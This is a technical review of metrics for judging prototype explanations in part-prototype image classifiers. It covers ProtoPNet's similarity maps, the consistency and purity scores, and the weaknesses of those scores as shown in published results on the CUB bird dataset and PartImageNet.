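# Metrics and Benchmarks for the Quality of Prototype Explanations

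## Part-prototype explanations and what a quality score tests

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares regions of a photograph with examples from its training. Given a picture of a bird, it might match one region with a stored woodpecker head and another with a stored woodpecker wing, add up the strength of the matches and output "woodpecker". The matched pairs of pictures also serve as the explanation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such network, ProtoPNet.

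Most methods for explaining a neural network estimate its reasons after it has made a prediction. In part-prototype networks, the comparisons with prototypes are steps in the calculation, so every prediction seems to come with an explanation, though it may not be a good one. For some years researchers mostly argued that their explanations were good by printing a few attractive examples. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) criticised this habit in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* and proposed two numerical scores. Other groups have since added many more. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on these networks in *This looks like what?* and still count the lack of standardised evaluation among the open problems.

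### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns the photograph into a feature map: a coarse grid with a list of numbers, a vector, in each cell. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels the grid is 7 by 7. A prototype is one more vector of the same length. The network takes the squared distance d² between the prototype and the vector in each cell and converts it into a similarity,

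s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A small distance gives a large similarity. The 49 similarities, laid out on the grid, form the prototype's similarity map, and the network keeps only the largest of them.

Suppose, for example, that the grid is 3 by 3 and the photograph shows a woodpecker with its head in the upper right. The vector in that corner is at a squared distance of 0.02 from a "woodpecker head" prototype, so its similarity is log(1.02/0.02), or about 3.9. The cell below, on the neck, is at a squared distance of 0.1 and has a similarity of 2.4. Cells of plain background are at a squared distance of 2 and have a similarity of 0.4.

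| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Bottom | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The network keeps the 3.9 and drops the other eight values. Say it has three more prototypes, whose best matches are 2.4 for a woodpecker wing, 1.1 for a sparrow head and 1.6 for a sparrow wing. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker total is 3.9 + 2.4 = 6.3 and the sparrow total is 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.7. A softmax function turns these totals into probabilities of roughly 97 and 3 percent.

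The real ProtoPNet computes the same sum with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. A step during training replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, and that photograph supplies the prototype's picture.

The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero so that the network relies less on ruling species out. Huang and colleagues found that this stage can also turn some own-species weights negative. A strong match with a woodpecker head then lowers the score for "woodpecker", and a user who sees only the matched pictures would not know this.

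The class score uses the 3.9 but not the location of the best match that produced it. The software uses that location only when it draws a picture for the user, and many of the problems arise in that step.

### The marked region

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet's software enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the map's 49 values. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the 5 percent of pixels with the highest values. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle is about 50 pixels on a side if they all lie together. But if the map has one peak on the head and another on the tail, the rectangle can cover most of the bird.

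Other groups draw the region differently. ProtoTree, a later network, sets every cell except the best one to zero before enlarging the map. Huang and colleagues use a box of fixed size centred on the peak. Several metrics check which parts of the bird lie inside the marked region, so changing only the drawing rule can change a network's score.

A deeper objection is that enlarging the map assumes the upper right cell of the grid describes the upper right of the photograph. Each cell actually depends on a patch of pixels, called its receptive field, which gets very large in deep networks. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated that the average receptive field is the entire image for most of the networks in earlier studies. The smallest they found was about 70 percent of the image. They argue that there is therefore no basis for saying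 that the 5 percent inside the rectangle produced the match. They add that the smooth enlarged map leads non-experts to believe that the importance of every pixel has been estimated, when the underlying grid is far too coarse for that.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared the enlarged map with prototypical relevance propagation, a method that traces the best similarity score back through the network to the pixels behind it. They counted a region as missing the bird if less than 5 percent of it fell on the bird. For a ProtoTree, 51.9 percent of the matched regions in test photographs missed the bird with the enlarged map, compared with 0.5 percent with relevance propagation. The network and its decisions were identical, so anyone judging by the enlarged maps would have wrongly concluded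 that it classifies birds by the branches they sit on. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet50 backbone, the gap was small (8.8 against 8.0 percent), probably because its photographs had been cropped to the bird and contained little background.

They also blanked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2 percent of the image, and measured the change in the similarity score. On their scale, 200 means the deletions had no effect. The enlarged maps of ProtoTree's prototypes scored 196, so the pixels they highlighted contributed almost nothing to the match. Relevance propagation scored 153, which is better but not impressive.

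When relevance propagation chose the pixels for larger deletions, the average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after under 2 percent of the image was deleted for the ResNet50 ProtoPNet, and around 7 percent for ProtoTree. This partly weakens the receptive-field objection, because a match that could in principle depend on every pixel seems to depend mostly on a small patch. The enlarged map still often marks the wrong patch.

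Even a well-placed rectangular patch can mislead viewers. Elhadri and colleagues note that such a patch usually contains several visual features, and a viewer may settle on the one they expected to see.

### The networks and the photographs

Five networks besides ProtoPNet recur in studies of these metrics. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree and needs about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. TesNet keeps ten prototypes per class but places them on a Grassmann manifold, a geometric space whose points are subspaces, to disentangle them. Deformable ProtoPNet assembles each prototype from smaller pieces whose relative positions can shift with the bird's pose. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues,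 2023) uses the channels of the feature map as prototypes instead of separate prototype vectors.

In PIP-Net, the channel values in each grid cell sum to 1, ideally with one channel at 1 and the rest at 0. A channel's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its highest value anywhere in the photograph. Class weights cannot be negative, so evidence can only raise a class's total, and a photograph that contains none of the prototypes should score near zero for every class.

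ProtoPool, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet reuse ProtoPNet's code, including the routine that enlarges the similarity map. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore expect the same drawing errors in them, though they tested only ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

To check whether a prototype marks a wing, a researcher needs photographs in which people have labelled the wings. The standard collection is CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Of these, 5,794 are test images, or about 29 per species. The labels include an outline of each bird and 15 keypoints, which are single dots on parts such as the beak, crown or tail. PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, instead has masks, which label every pixel that belongs to a part. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses these masks for 40 classes of part.

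The difference affects what a score can detect. With a keypoint, a researcher can check only whether a box contains it. A box that covers half a wing counts as a miss if it doesn't include the wing's keypoint, while a huge box counts as a hit for nearly every part of the bird. Several of CUB's keypoints are also close together on the head, so one modest box there can contain them all. With a mask, a researcher can measure how much of the part the region covers and how much of the region falls outside the part.

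### Five questions and twelve properties

People use "quality" to mean at least five different things when they evaluate prototype explanations. One is whether each prototype represents a single concept. Nauta and colleagues give an example with clip-art scenes, where one class contains every picture with a sun or a dog and the other contains the rest. A network that pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes could learn one prototype for both sun and dog. The network would classify perfectly, but people would not understand the prototype.

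A prototype might also change meaning when a photograph gets a little noise or compression, so researchers test whether it stays the same under such harmless changes. They also test whether the marked region holds the evidence for the match, whether the explanation as a whole reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether people can do anything useful with it. Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, the sun-and-dog prototype could be stable under noise and still mix two unrelated things.

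Nauta and Seifert (2023) divide the subject more finely in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, into twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co". They review existing evaluations for each property and recommend what to test next.

| Property | What it describes | What the review recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | More realistic synthetic images; deletion of every matching region, since a car has four tyres |
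| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | More tests of whether people can predict the output |
| Consistency | Same explanation for the same input, and after retraining | Measuring the effect of random seeds and other chance factors |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar images | Comparing robustness with that of ordinary classifiers |
| Contrastivity | Differences between explanations for different outcomes | Checking whether different prototypes match in different places |
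| Covariate complexity | How hard the prototypes are to understand | Harder odd-one-out tests |
| Compactness | Size of the explanation | Never judging by size alone |
| Composition | Layout and format | Comparing layouts with the prototypes held fixed |
| Confidence | Presence and accuracy of probability information | Checking reliability, including on unfamiliar images |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | Studies in real applications |
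| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge | Fuller surveys of satisfaction and trust |
| Controllability | Whether a user can adjust the explanation | Letting users suppress or modify prototypes |

Whether a part-prototype has a single meaning falls mainly under covariate complexity. It also involves some coherence, because the usual test is agreement with parts that people chose to label. Continuity covers whether an explanation survives harmless changes, and correctness covers whether the marked region holds the evidence. Whether the explanation gives the model's reasons involves correctness, completeness and contrastivity. Usefulness to people falls mostly under context, though completeness also partly concerns people.

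In their review, Nauta and Seifert don't count the studies of each property, but they have little to report on some. For confidence, they mostly report which networks output probabilities, and they leave the reliability of those probabilities to future work. For controllability, they describe existing networks as essentially static and cite only one precedent, which comes from outside the field. Few tests involve domain experts or real working conditions. Agreement with annotated parts is much better covered because the labels already exist and no participants are needed.

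They also hold that part-prototype networks satisfy some properties by design. The decision is the weighted sum of the similarity scores, so the reasoning is automatically correct and covers the output, and a different answer must come from different scores. They make an exception only for the picture of the prototype, which may not be faithful. Xu-Darme and colleagues doubt that these networks deserve the label "explainable by design" at all, because the similarity itself comes out of a deep network that nobody can read, and some matches look unintelligible even with better pictures. Both sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether a transparent sum of opaque similarities is an explanation, which seems a good reason to measure more than the sum.

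### Three meanings of "consistency"

The term "consistency" in the table is particularly confusing. In the Co-12 list, it means repeatability. A network should produce the same explanation whenever it is given the same photograph, and a second network trained from a different random start should produce that explanation too.

Huang and colleagues' consistency score is the share of prototypes whose marked region contains the same annotated part in a large enough fraction of the test images of their class. A prototype that marks a wing in one photograph and a tail in the next fails this test, even if it is repeatable, meaning that it marks the same region of a given photograph every time the network runs.

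Concept consistency is a third measure, which Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) adapted in *CFM* from earlier work by Pham and colleagues, along with measures of locality and impurity. Like Huang and colleagues' consistency score, it concerns the same part across images, but it uses the overlap between a concept's active area and part masks instead of counting keypoints in a box. The scales are not comparable. A consistency score of 16.3 percent would mean that about five prototypes in six had failed, but Pardyl and colleagues report a concept consistency of 16.3 percent on PartImageNet for their own system, DisParQ, as the best result among the self-supervised methods they compared.

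## The consistency score: does a prototype mark the same part in every image?

Huang and colleagues' consistency score is the share of prototypes that keep marking the same part. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the highest point of the enlarged similarity map. They then record a 1 for each of CUB's 15 keypoints that falls inside the box and a 0 for each one outside. A box over a bird's face might give a 1 for the beak, the forehead and the left eye, and a 0 for the other twelve parts.

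The next step is an average for each part. For part i,

a_i = (photographs with part i inside the box) / (photographs with part i visible).

The formula in Huang and colleagues' main paper divides by all the test photographs of the species. In the supplement, they divide only by the photographs that show the part, because a box can't contain a part that isn't visible.

A prototype counts as consistent if the largest of its 15 averages is at least 0.8. For a network with M prototypes,

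consistency score = (number of prototypes whose largest a_i is at least 0.8) / M.

One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo marks the head in nearly every image, and its largest average is 0.97. A second marks the wing in one photograph, the belly in another and the feet in a third. Huang and colleagues give its largest average as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another, both too low for the prototype to count as consistent.

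ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes between species, so they need a different rule. For ProtoPool, Huang and colleagues used only the species with the highest assignment score for each prototype, so the result doesn't show whether the prototype marks the same part in its other species. For ProtoTree, they used the 30 photographs that matched each prototype best. That seems likely to raise the consistency score, because the best matches should look the most alike.

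### Near misses and the threshold

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, all showing the beak. One prototype's box contains the beak in 26 of them, a fraction of 0.87, so the prototype passes. Another prototype's box contains the beak in 23, a fraction of 0.77, and this prototype fails if its box contains no other part more often. A network with only these two prototypes would then have a consistency score of 50 percent, although their counts differ by only three photographs.

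The result also depends on how many photographs show the part. If the beak were hidden in two of the photographs where the second prototype missed it, that prototype's fraction would be 23 out of 28, or 0.82. Both prototypes would then pass, and the score would be 100 percent.

Carmichael and colleagues call the threshold of 0.8 arbitrary. They propose a soft score instead, which is the average of the prototypes' best rates with no cut-off. For the two prototypes in the first example, it would be 82 percent. The choice can change which network looks better, as three invented networks with ten prototypes each show:

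| Best rate of each prototype | Consistency score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.77 | 0% | 77% |
| All ten at 0.87 | 100% | 87% |
| Five at 1.00 and five at 0.30 | 50% | 65% |

The network in the last row has a far better consistency score than the one in the first row, but a worse soft score. Someone who wants to rely on individual prototypes might well prefer the last network, provided they know which five to trust. The soft score does not show this advantage, but it does reflect how close the failing prototypes came to passing, which the consistency score leaves out.

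Most of the soft scores that Carmichael and colleagues computed fell between 0.6 and 0.8. If many individual prototypes are also in that range, a low consistency score can result from many prototypes falling just short of the 0.8 threshold, and a slightly lower threshold would raise the score sharply. They kept the threshold at 0.8 in their published comparisons so that their figures could be compared with earlier ones. Reporting both scores would take no extra work, since they come from the same averages.

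### Results on CUB

Huang and colleagues scored five earlier networks and three versions of their own network, which other researchers call SDFA-SA or EvalProtoPNet. They built each one on five backbones, the standard convolutional networks that produce the feature map. All figures are percentages.

| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet152 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
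| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| SDFA-SA, base version | 52.9 | 50.7 | 44.6 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| SDFA-SA, with score aggregation | 67.5 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SDFA-SA, full version | 70.6 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 72.0 |

Even with ProtoPNet's best backbone, nearly 1,400 of its 2,000 prototypes fail the consistency test. This is a poor result because the network's explanations depend on each prototype standing for a part.

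The backbone makes a large difference. ProtoPNet's score doubles between ResNet34 and VGG19, while TesNet's drops. But the five earlier networks finish in the same order on all five backbones, so the score is probably picking up a real difference between them. Retraining doesn't seem to move it much either. ProtoPool scored 34.6 on a ResNet50 backbone, and sets of three and five such networks, each trained from a different random start, scored 34.3 and 34.4. (An average over a set can hide differences between its members.)

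SDFA-SA gets its higher scores from two additions to a revised ProtoPNet. One of them, score aggregation, lets each prototype add only to its own species' total. In the original ProtoPNet, training pushes a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing to match that wing but ignore the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and Huang and colleagues argue that this conflict disturbs the match. Removing the conflict raised the consistency score by 6 to 15 points.

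The other addition, shallow-deep feature alignment, trains the network to keep the spatial layout of an early feature map in the last one, so that the last map's cells line up better with the photograph. It added 2 to 6 points, a smaller gain than one might expect given how often the enlarged map marks the wrong place.

The pattern holds for other photographs and backbones. On PartImageNet, Huang and colleagues report consistency scores of 10.6 to 27.3 for ProtoPNet, 23.9 to 48.1 for TesNet and 34.5 to 55.3 for the full SDFA-SA. On CUB with three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, ProtoPNet scored 12.3 to 27.3 and SDFA-SA 48.8 to 58.3. Huang and colleagues also found that the consistency score tends to rise with accuracy and with their stability score, which compares the marked parts before and after they add noise.

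### Later networks

A network can score well without learning prototypes during training. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, started from ordinary trained classifiers. They factorised the features of each species' photographs into recurring components that can add together but not cancel out. They then adjusted the components until they summed exactly to the classifier's weights for that species.

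With three such prototypes per species, they scored 62.3 on ResNet34, 60.0 on ResNet152, 49.7 on VGG19, 65.2 on DenseNet121 and 60.0 on DenseNet161. These scores are far higher than ProtoPNet's, and the classifier's predictions stay the same. But Tan and colleagues compared their results only with the base version of SDFA-SA, and the full version scores higher than theirs on all five backbones.

ProtoPNet still performs poorly with better backbones. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained the older networks with DINO and DINOv2 backbones, which are vision transformers trained on images without labels. They compared these networks with their own, whose prototypes are averages of clusters of image features. They also measured distinctiveness, which is 100 percent minus the average overlap between the boxes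 of a species' prototypes in the same photograph. The table gives their results for the larger DINOv2 model, with three and five prototypes per species.

| Network | Consistency, 3 prototypes | Consistency, 5 prototypes | Distinctiveness, 3 prototypes | Distinctiveness, 5 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| ProtoPool | 29.8 | 29.3 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
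| TesNet | 36.3 | 58.6 | 41.2 | 81.9 |
| SDFA-SA | 67.8 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 72.1 |
| Clustered prototypes | 61.2 | 66.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 |

In this test, ProtoPNet classified 88 percent of the photographs correctly, although almost none of its prototypes were consistent. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, its strongest matches are mostly scattered over the background, which has no keypoints. Across their three backbones, consistency scores ranged from 0.8 to 4.8 for ProtoPNet, from 35.5 to 67.8 for TesNet, and from 45.7 to 66.4 for their own network.

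The consistency score does not penalise prototypes for marking the same part as each other. Three prototypes on the head can all pass, even though they show the user much the same evidence. With three prototypes per species, SDFA-SA has the highest consistency, but the distinctiveness columns show that its boxes overlap by about 74 percent on average. The consistency score also varies with the number of prototypes. TesNet gained 22 points when it went from three per species to five, so a score for three is hard to compare with one for ten.

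Comparisons in later papers often mix such settings. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report 50.5 for their network, which gives each species its own fixed set of prototype directions. Their table lists 49.8 for PIP-Net, 71.2 for LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape, and 9.9 for ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes across species. They copied earlier results where they could and computed the rest, so the figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool are the ResNet152 ones from the CUB benchmark. OPAL comes second in the table, but the table omits the full SDFA-SA, which scored 62.1 on ResNet152.

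LucidPPN's lead also needs a caveat, because the network trains with part masks from a separate part-discovery model. These masks help it find parts, which is what the consistency score tests, and Carretero and colleagues suggest that they may explain some of its score.

The paper's most useful result comes from comparing OPAL with a version that lacks two components, one that makes prototypes compete for each location and one that ties each prototype to its single best location. Without them, consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 but accuracy only fell from 85.6 to 85.0 percent, so anyone who looked at accuracy alone would have missed the loss of consistency.

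One set of figures doesn't fit with the others. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 93.7 on CUB for a network that measures distance along the curved surface on which a species' features lie. It also reports 92.9 for straight-line distance, the kind ProtoPNet uses, but ProtoPNet never got above 31.6 in the original benchmark. The paper cites that benchmark's protocol but doesn't give a box size or a threshold. Something in the measurement must differ, so it would be a mistake to read 93.7 as an improvement on 72.0.

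### What fits in the box

Carmichael and colleagues object to the fixed box as well as the threshold. The box is the same size for every network, regardless of how large a region influences a match. It covers 5,184 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, or about 10 percent. That is twice the area of ProtoPNet's own rectangle when the most activated pixels lie close together.

The box is also large compared with the cells of the 7 by 7 grid behind the similarity map. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, and the box extends 36 pixels in each direction from its centre. A keypoint in the middle of a cell will therefore be inside the box even when the best match is in one of the eight neighbouring cells.

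This leniency favors prototypes that mark the head. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints are on the head and neck: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes. The other eight are spread over the back, breast, belly, tail, wings and legs. Because a prototype needs only one keypoint that falls in its box often enough, a box on the head can pass with any of several.

A prototype can pass as consistent on a part that it may never have matched. For example, a prototype might match the beak in some photographs and the crown or throat in others. Over 30 photographs, its box might contain the beak 19 times, the crown 21 times and the throat 18 times, none of which is enough to pass. But the eye lies between these parts, and the box might contain the left eye in 14 of the 15 photographs that show it. The prototype would then pass with a rate of 0.93 for the left eye.

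A prototype whose position varies just as much over a wing can hit only one keypoint. Head prototypes should therefore pass more easily, and a network with more of its prototypes on heads could score higher. Prototypes on other parts can still pass. Huang and colleagues show one for *Sayornis*, the phoebes, that marks the feet and reaches 0.93. Counting passes by part would show how strong the bias is.

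The position of the box matters even more than its size. Carmichael and colleagues placed the box according to each cell's receptive field instead of the enlarged similarity map. For their own network, PixPNet, on one VGG16 backbone, this raised the score from 44.1 to 69.5, even though the network and its predictions were identical. That 25-point gap is larger than most gaps between neighbouring networks in the CUB benchmark. Across ten backbones, the new method raised the score on eight, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on one.

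Huang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird, but Carmichael and colleagues did not, which further complicates the comparison. In an uncropped photograph the bird is smaller, so a 72-pixel box covers more of it and can contain more keypoints, although there is also more background that the prototype could match by mistake.

### Left wings, right wings and branches

CUB has separate keypoints for the left and right eye, leg and wing. Carmichael and colleagues object that a left wing and a right wing are the same kind of part. Training also flips photographs at random, which turns left wings into right ones, so it makes little sense to penalise a prototype for treating them alike. They therefore merge each pair into one part.

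The effect depends on how the birds are standing. Suppose that 10 of 30 photographs show only the left wing, 10 show only the right wing and 10 show both. A prototype marks a wing in every photograph, and where both are visible, it marks the left wing in five and the right wing in five. The left wing is then in the box in 15 of the 20 photographs that show it, a score of 0.75. The right wing scores the same, so the prototype fails. If the two wings are merged into one part, the box contains that part in all 30 photographs.

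If only six photographs showed both wings, and the rest were split evenly between left and right, the rate for each side would be 15 out of 18, or 0.83, and the prototype would pass without any merging. Dividing only by the photographs that show a part therefore partly solves the problem. Carmichael and colleagues follow the same rule, and also count a part as not shown if their preprocessing has cut it out of the picture.

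Background is harder to deal with. Prototypes often match things that help identify a species but are not part of the bird, such as branches, the sea or the hand of a person holding it, and CUB has no keypoints for these. A prototype that matches the sea in every gull photograph has a clear and constant meaning, but it fails the consistency test unless a keypoint happens to be nearby. A prototype that matches the branch under a perching bird may pass as a "leg" prototype, because the box around the branch also contains the feet.

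Merging parts or dropping the threshold doesn't help distinguish a prototype that marks the branch from one that marks the leg. For that, a researcher would need labels for the background, or a test that changes the branch and the leg separately. Both are easier with synthetic images, and *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the score to FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset.

The consistency score uses every test photograph of the species, even those where the prototype barely matches anything. In many bird species the male and female look different, so a prototype for the male's red crown has nothing to match in a photograph of the female, and its box may land anywhere. Purity, the measure used to evaluate PIP-Net, avoids this problem by counting only a prototype's best-matching patches.

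### What a chance baseline would require

The CUB benchmark doesn't include an estimate of how many prototypes would pass by luck. Boxes in uniformly random positions would be too easy a baseline to beat, because each would contain a given keypoint about 10 percent of the time, and the probability of 24 hits in 30 photographs would be practically zero.

A box that never moves is a more realistic baseline. In photographs cropped to the bird, the bird fills the frame, and birds of one species often sit in similar poses, so a box fixed at the centre would contain some part of the body much of the time. If the box contained one particular keypoint in 60 percent of photographs on average, the probability of at least 24 hits in 30 would be about 2 percent. At 75 percent, the probability would be about 35 percent, which is higher than ProtoPNet's score on any of the five backbones. The baseline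 score could therefore be negligible or very large, depending on how often the box contains the same keypoint, which someone would have to measure.

One good way to measure it would be to record where a prototype's best match falls in each of the 30 photographs, shuffle those positions randomly among the photographs, and compute the score again. A prototype that passes only because heads tend to be in the upper half of the picture would still pass after shuffling, while one whose match moves with the beak would usually fail. The shuffled score must also take the best of all 15 parts, as the real score does, because that gives each prototype 15 chances to pass.

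Shuffling would not detect a prototype that matches the branch under the feet, because that match follows the bird. It also would not fully correct for the crowded keypoints on the head. To correct for those, a researcher could place boxes at random within the head and count how many pass.

The closest thing to a baseline in these studies is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who removed the constraints that keep their clusters balanced. The resulting network had 9 percent accuracy and a consistency score of 4.1, so a badly trained network doesn't automatically score high on consistency, at least with their backbone and settings. A shuffled baseline is most needed for the 92.9 percent that Jia and colleagues report with plain distance matching.

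## Purity and overlap with part masks

Purity counts only a prototype's ten best matches, unlike the consistency score. Nauta and colleagues introduced it to test PIP-Net, assuming that an interpretable prototype should correspond to a single part, such as an eye or a wing.

For each prototype, they find the ten photographs with the highest similarity scores. In each photograph they take the patch of 32 by 32 pixels where the match occurred and check which of CUB's keypoints lie inside it. Then

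purity = (patches that contain the most frequent part) / 10.

A network's purity is the average over all the prototypes that its classifier uses. Suppose that a network has two prototypes, with these counts:

| | Prototype A | Prototype B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with the beak | 8 | 0 |
| Patches with the forehead | 5 | 0 |
| Patches with a wing | 0 | 5 |
| Patches with the tail | 0 | 4 |
| Purity | 0.8 | 0.5 |

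The network's purity is 0.65. Prototype A's counts add up to more than ten because one patch can contain both the beak and the forehead. Prototype B switches between wings and tails and still scores 0.5, so a prototype with no single meaning can have a mid-range purity.

Purity avoids some of the problems with the consistency score. Its patch has a fifth of the area of the 72-pixel box, so it is less likely to contain a neighbouring keypoint by accident. Purity also has no pass threshold, so a near miss lowers the score only slightly. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, count left and right wings as the same part and use whichever keypoint is nearer to the patch.

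### Why ten patches, and what they miss

The scale of similarity scores varies between networks. PIP-Net's scores run from 0 to 1, while a ProtoPNet prototype can score above 6. Using a fixed number of patches lets researchers compare the networks without choosing a threshold for each one.

Purity covers only a prototype's ten best-matching photographs, less than 0.2 percent of CUB's test set. PIP-Net ignores presence scores below 0.1, but a match of 0.4 can still contribute to a prediction and appear in its explanation. For example, a prototype might match the red crowns of woodpeckers at 0.95 in ten photographs and red berries at 0.4 in forty others. Its purity would be 1.0 because no berry photograph is among the top ten, yet the explanation for each of those forty photographs would present a berry as looking like a woodpecker's crown.

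Rare prototypes have the reverse problem. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and some prototypes have fewer than ten good matches, so weaker matches fill the remaining places. A prototype with six clear matches on the beak and four poor ones elsewhere gets a purity of 0.6, even if it is perfectly reliable whenever its part is present.

Nauta and colleagues used a different version on PartImageNet. They took every patch where a prototype's presence score was above 0.5 and measured the share that overlapped the same part mask. The average over PIP-Net's 262 prototypes was 92 percent. This is better evidence that the prototypes keep their meaning beyond their ten best matches, though it leaves out matches between 0.1 and 0.5. The test is also easier in one respect, because a patch only has to overlap the part, not contain its centre, and nearly any patch on an animal's body will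 overlap the body mask.

### Purity on CUB

Nauta and colleagues measured purity on both training and test photographs. All the networks they compared use a ResNet backbone except the last, which uses ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

| Network | Backbone | Prototypes | Purity, training | Purity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 400 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
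| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Among the four older networks, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity. Nauta and colleagues relate this to their sun-and-dog example, since a network with few prototypes is more likely to represent two things with one prototype. The number of prototypes can't be the whole explanation, because ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number but very different purity scores.

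ProtoTree's purity of 0.13 may be low partly because the patches are drawn in the wrong place. Each patch is drawn at the image position of the best-matching grid cell, on the assumption that the pixels behind the match are there. The same assumption made over half of ProtoTree's enlarged maps miss the bird in Xu-Darme and colleagues' test. If the pixels are somewhere else, purity is calculated on the wrong patch. Nobody seems to have recalculated it with relevance propagation, which would show how much of the low score comes from the prototypes themselves.

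Purity also varies a lot between prototypes. PIP-Net's average of 0.92 has a standard deviation of 0.16, which would happen if, for example, four fifths of the prototypes had a purity of 1.0 and the rest had 0.6. ProtoPNet's standard deviation is 0.21, so it probably has some quite pure prototypes too.

PIP-Net starts its training without class labels. It learns to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch, for instance with different brightness or colour. After this stage, purity was 0.61 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet. Training on the species labels then raised purity by about 0.33 in each case. The label-free stage therefore explains only part of PIP-Net's high purity, although that stage was designed to produce it.

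### How much depends on the grid

PIP-Net also has a finer grid than the networks it beat. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree divide the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches that don't overlap, so the beak may lie on the border between two patches, and a match in the wrong one counts as a miss. Nauta and colleagues changed the last layers of the backbone to give PIP-Net a grid of 28 by 28 with ResNet and 26 by 26 with ConvNeXt. With ConvNeXt, neighbouring patches are only about 8 pixels apart, so one can nearly always be centred on the beak.

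In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) retrained PIP-Net with the standard 7 by 7 grid and allowed only the final stage of its backbone to adapt. The retrained network's purity on training photographs was 0.35, compared with the original 0.92. Their own network, also called ProtoQuant, leaves the backbone untouched and compares each grid cell with a fixed list of learned vectors. It scored 0.47.

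The retrained PIP-Net differed in both its grid and its amount of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A finer grid is probably not enough by itself. Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, gave an older network called HPnet a 28 by 28 grid, and its purity did not improve. In later tests with a frozen DINOv2 backbone, Pardyl and colleagues measured a purity of 0.47 for PIP-Net and 0.25 for ProtoQuant, about half of ProtoQuant's published figure. A purity score describes a network together with its backbone, grid and training, so it makes little sense to quote 0.92 as the purity of PIP-Net in general.

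### Splitting mixed prototypes

One remedy for a prototype that mixes two things is to split it. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) do this in *Personalized Interpretability* with YoursProtoP, which copies a PIP-Net prototype, sorts the patches that match it into two groups, and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other. The rest of the network stays frozen at this stage. A user can sort the patches, or an algorithm can group them so that their features are similar within each group and different between groups.

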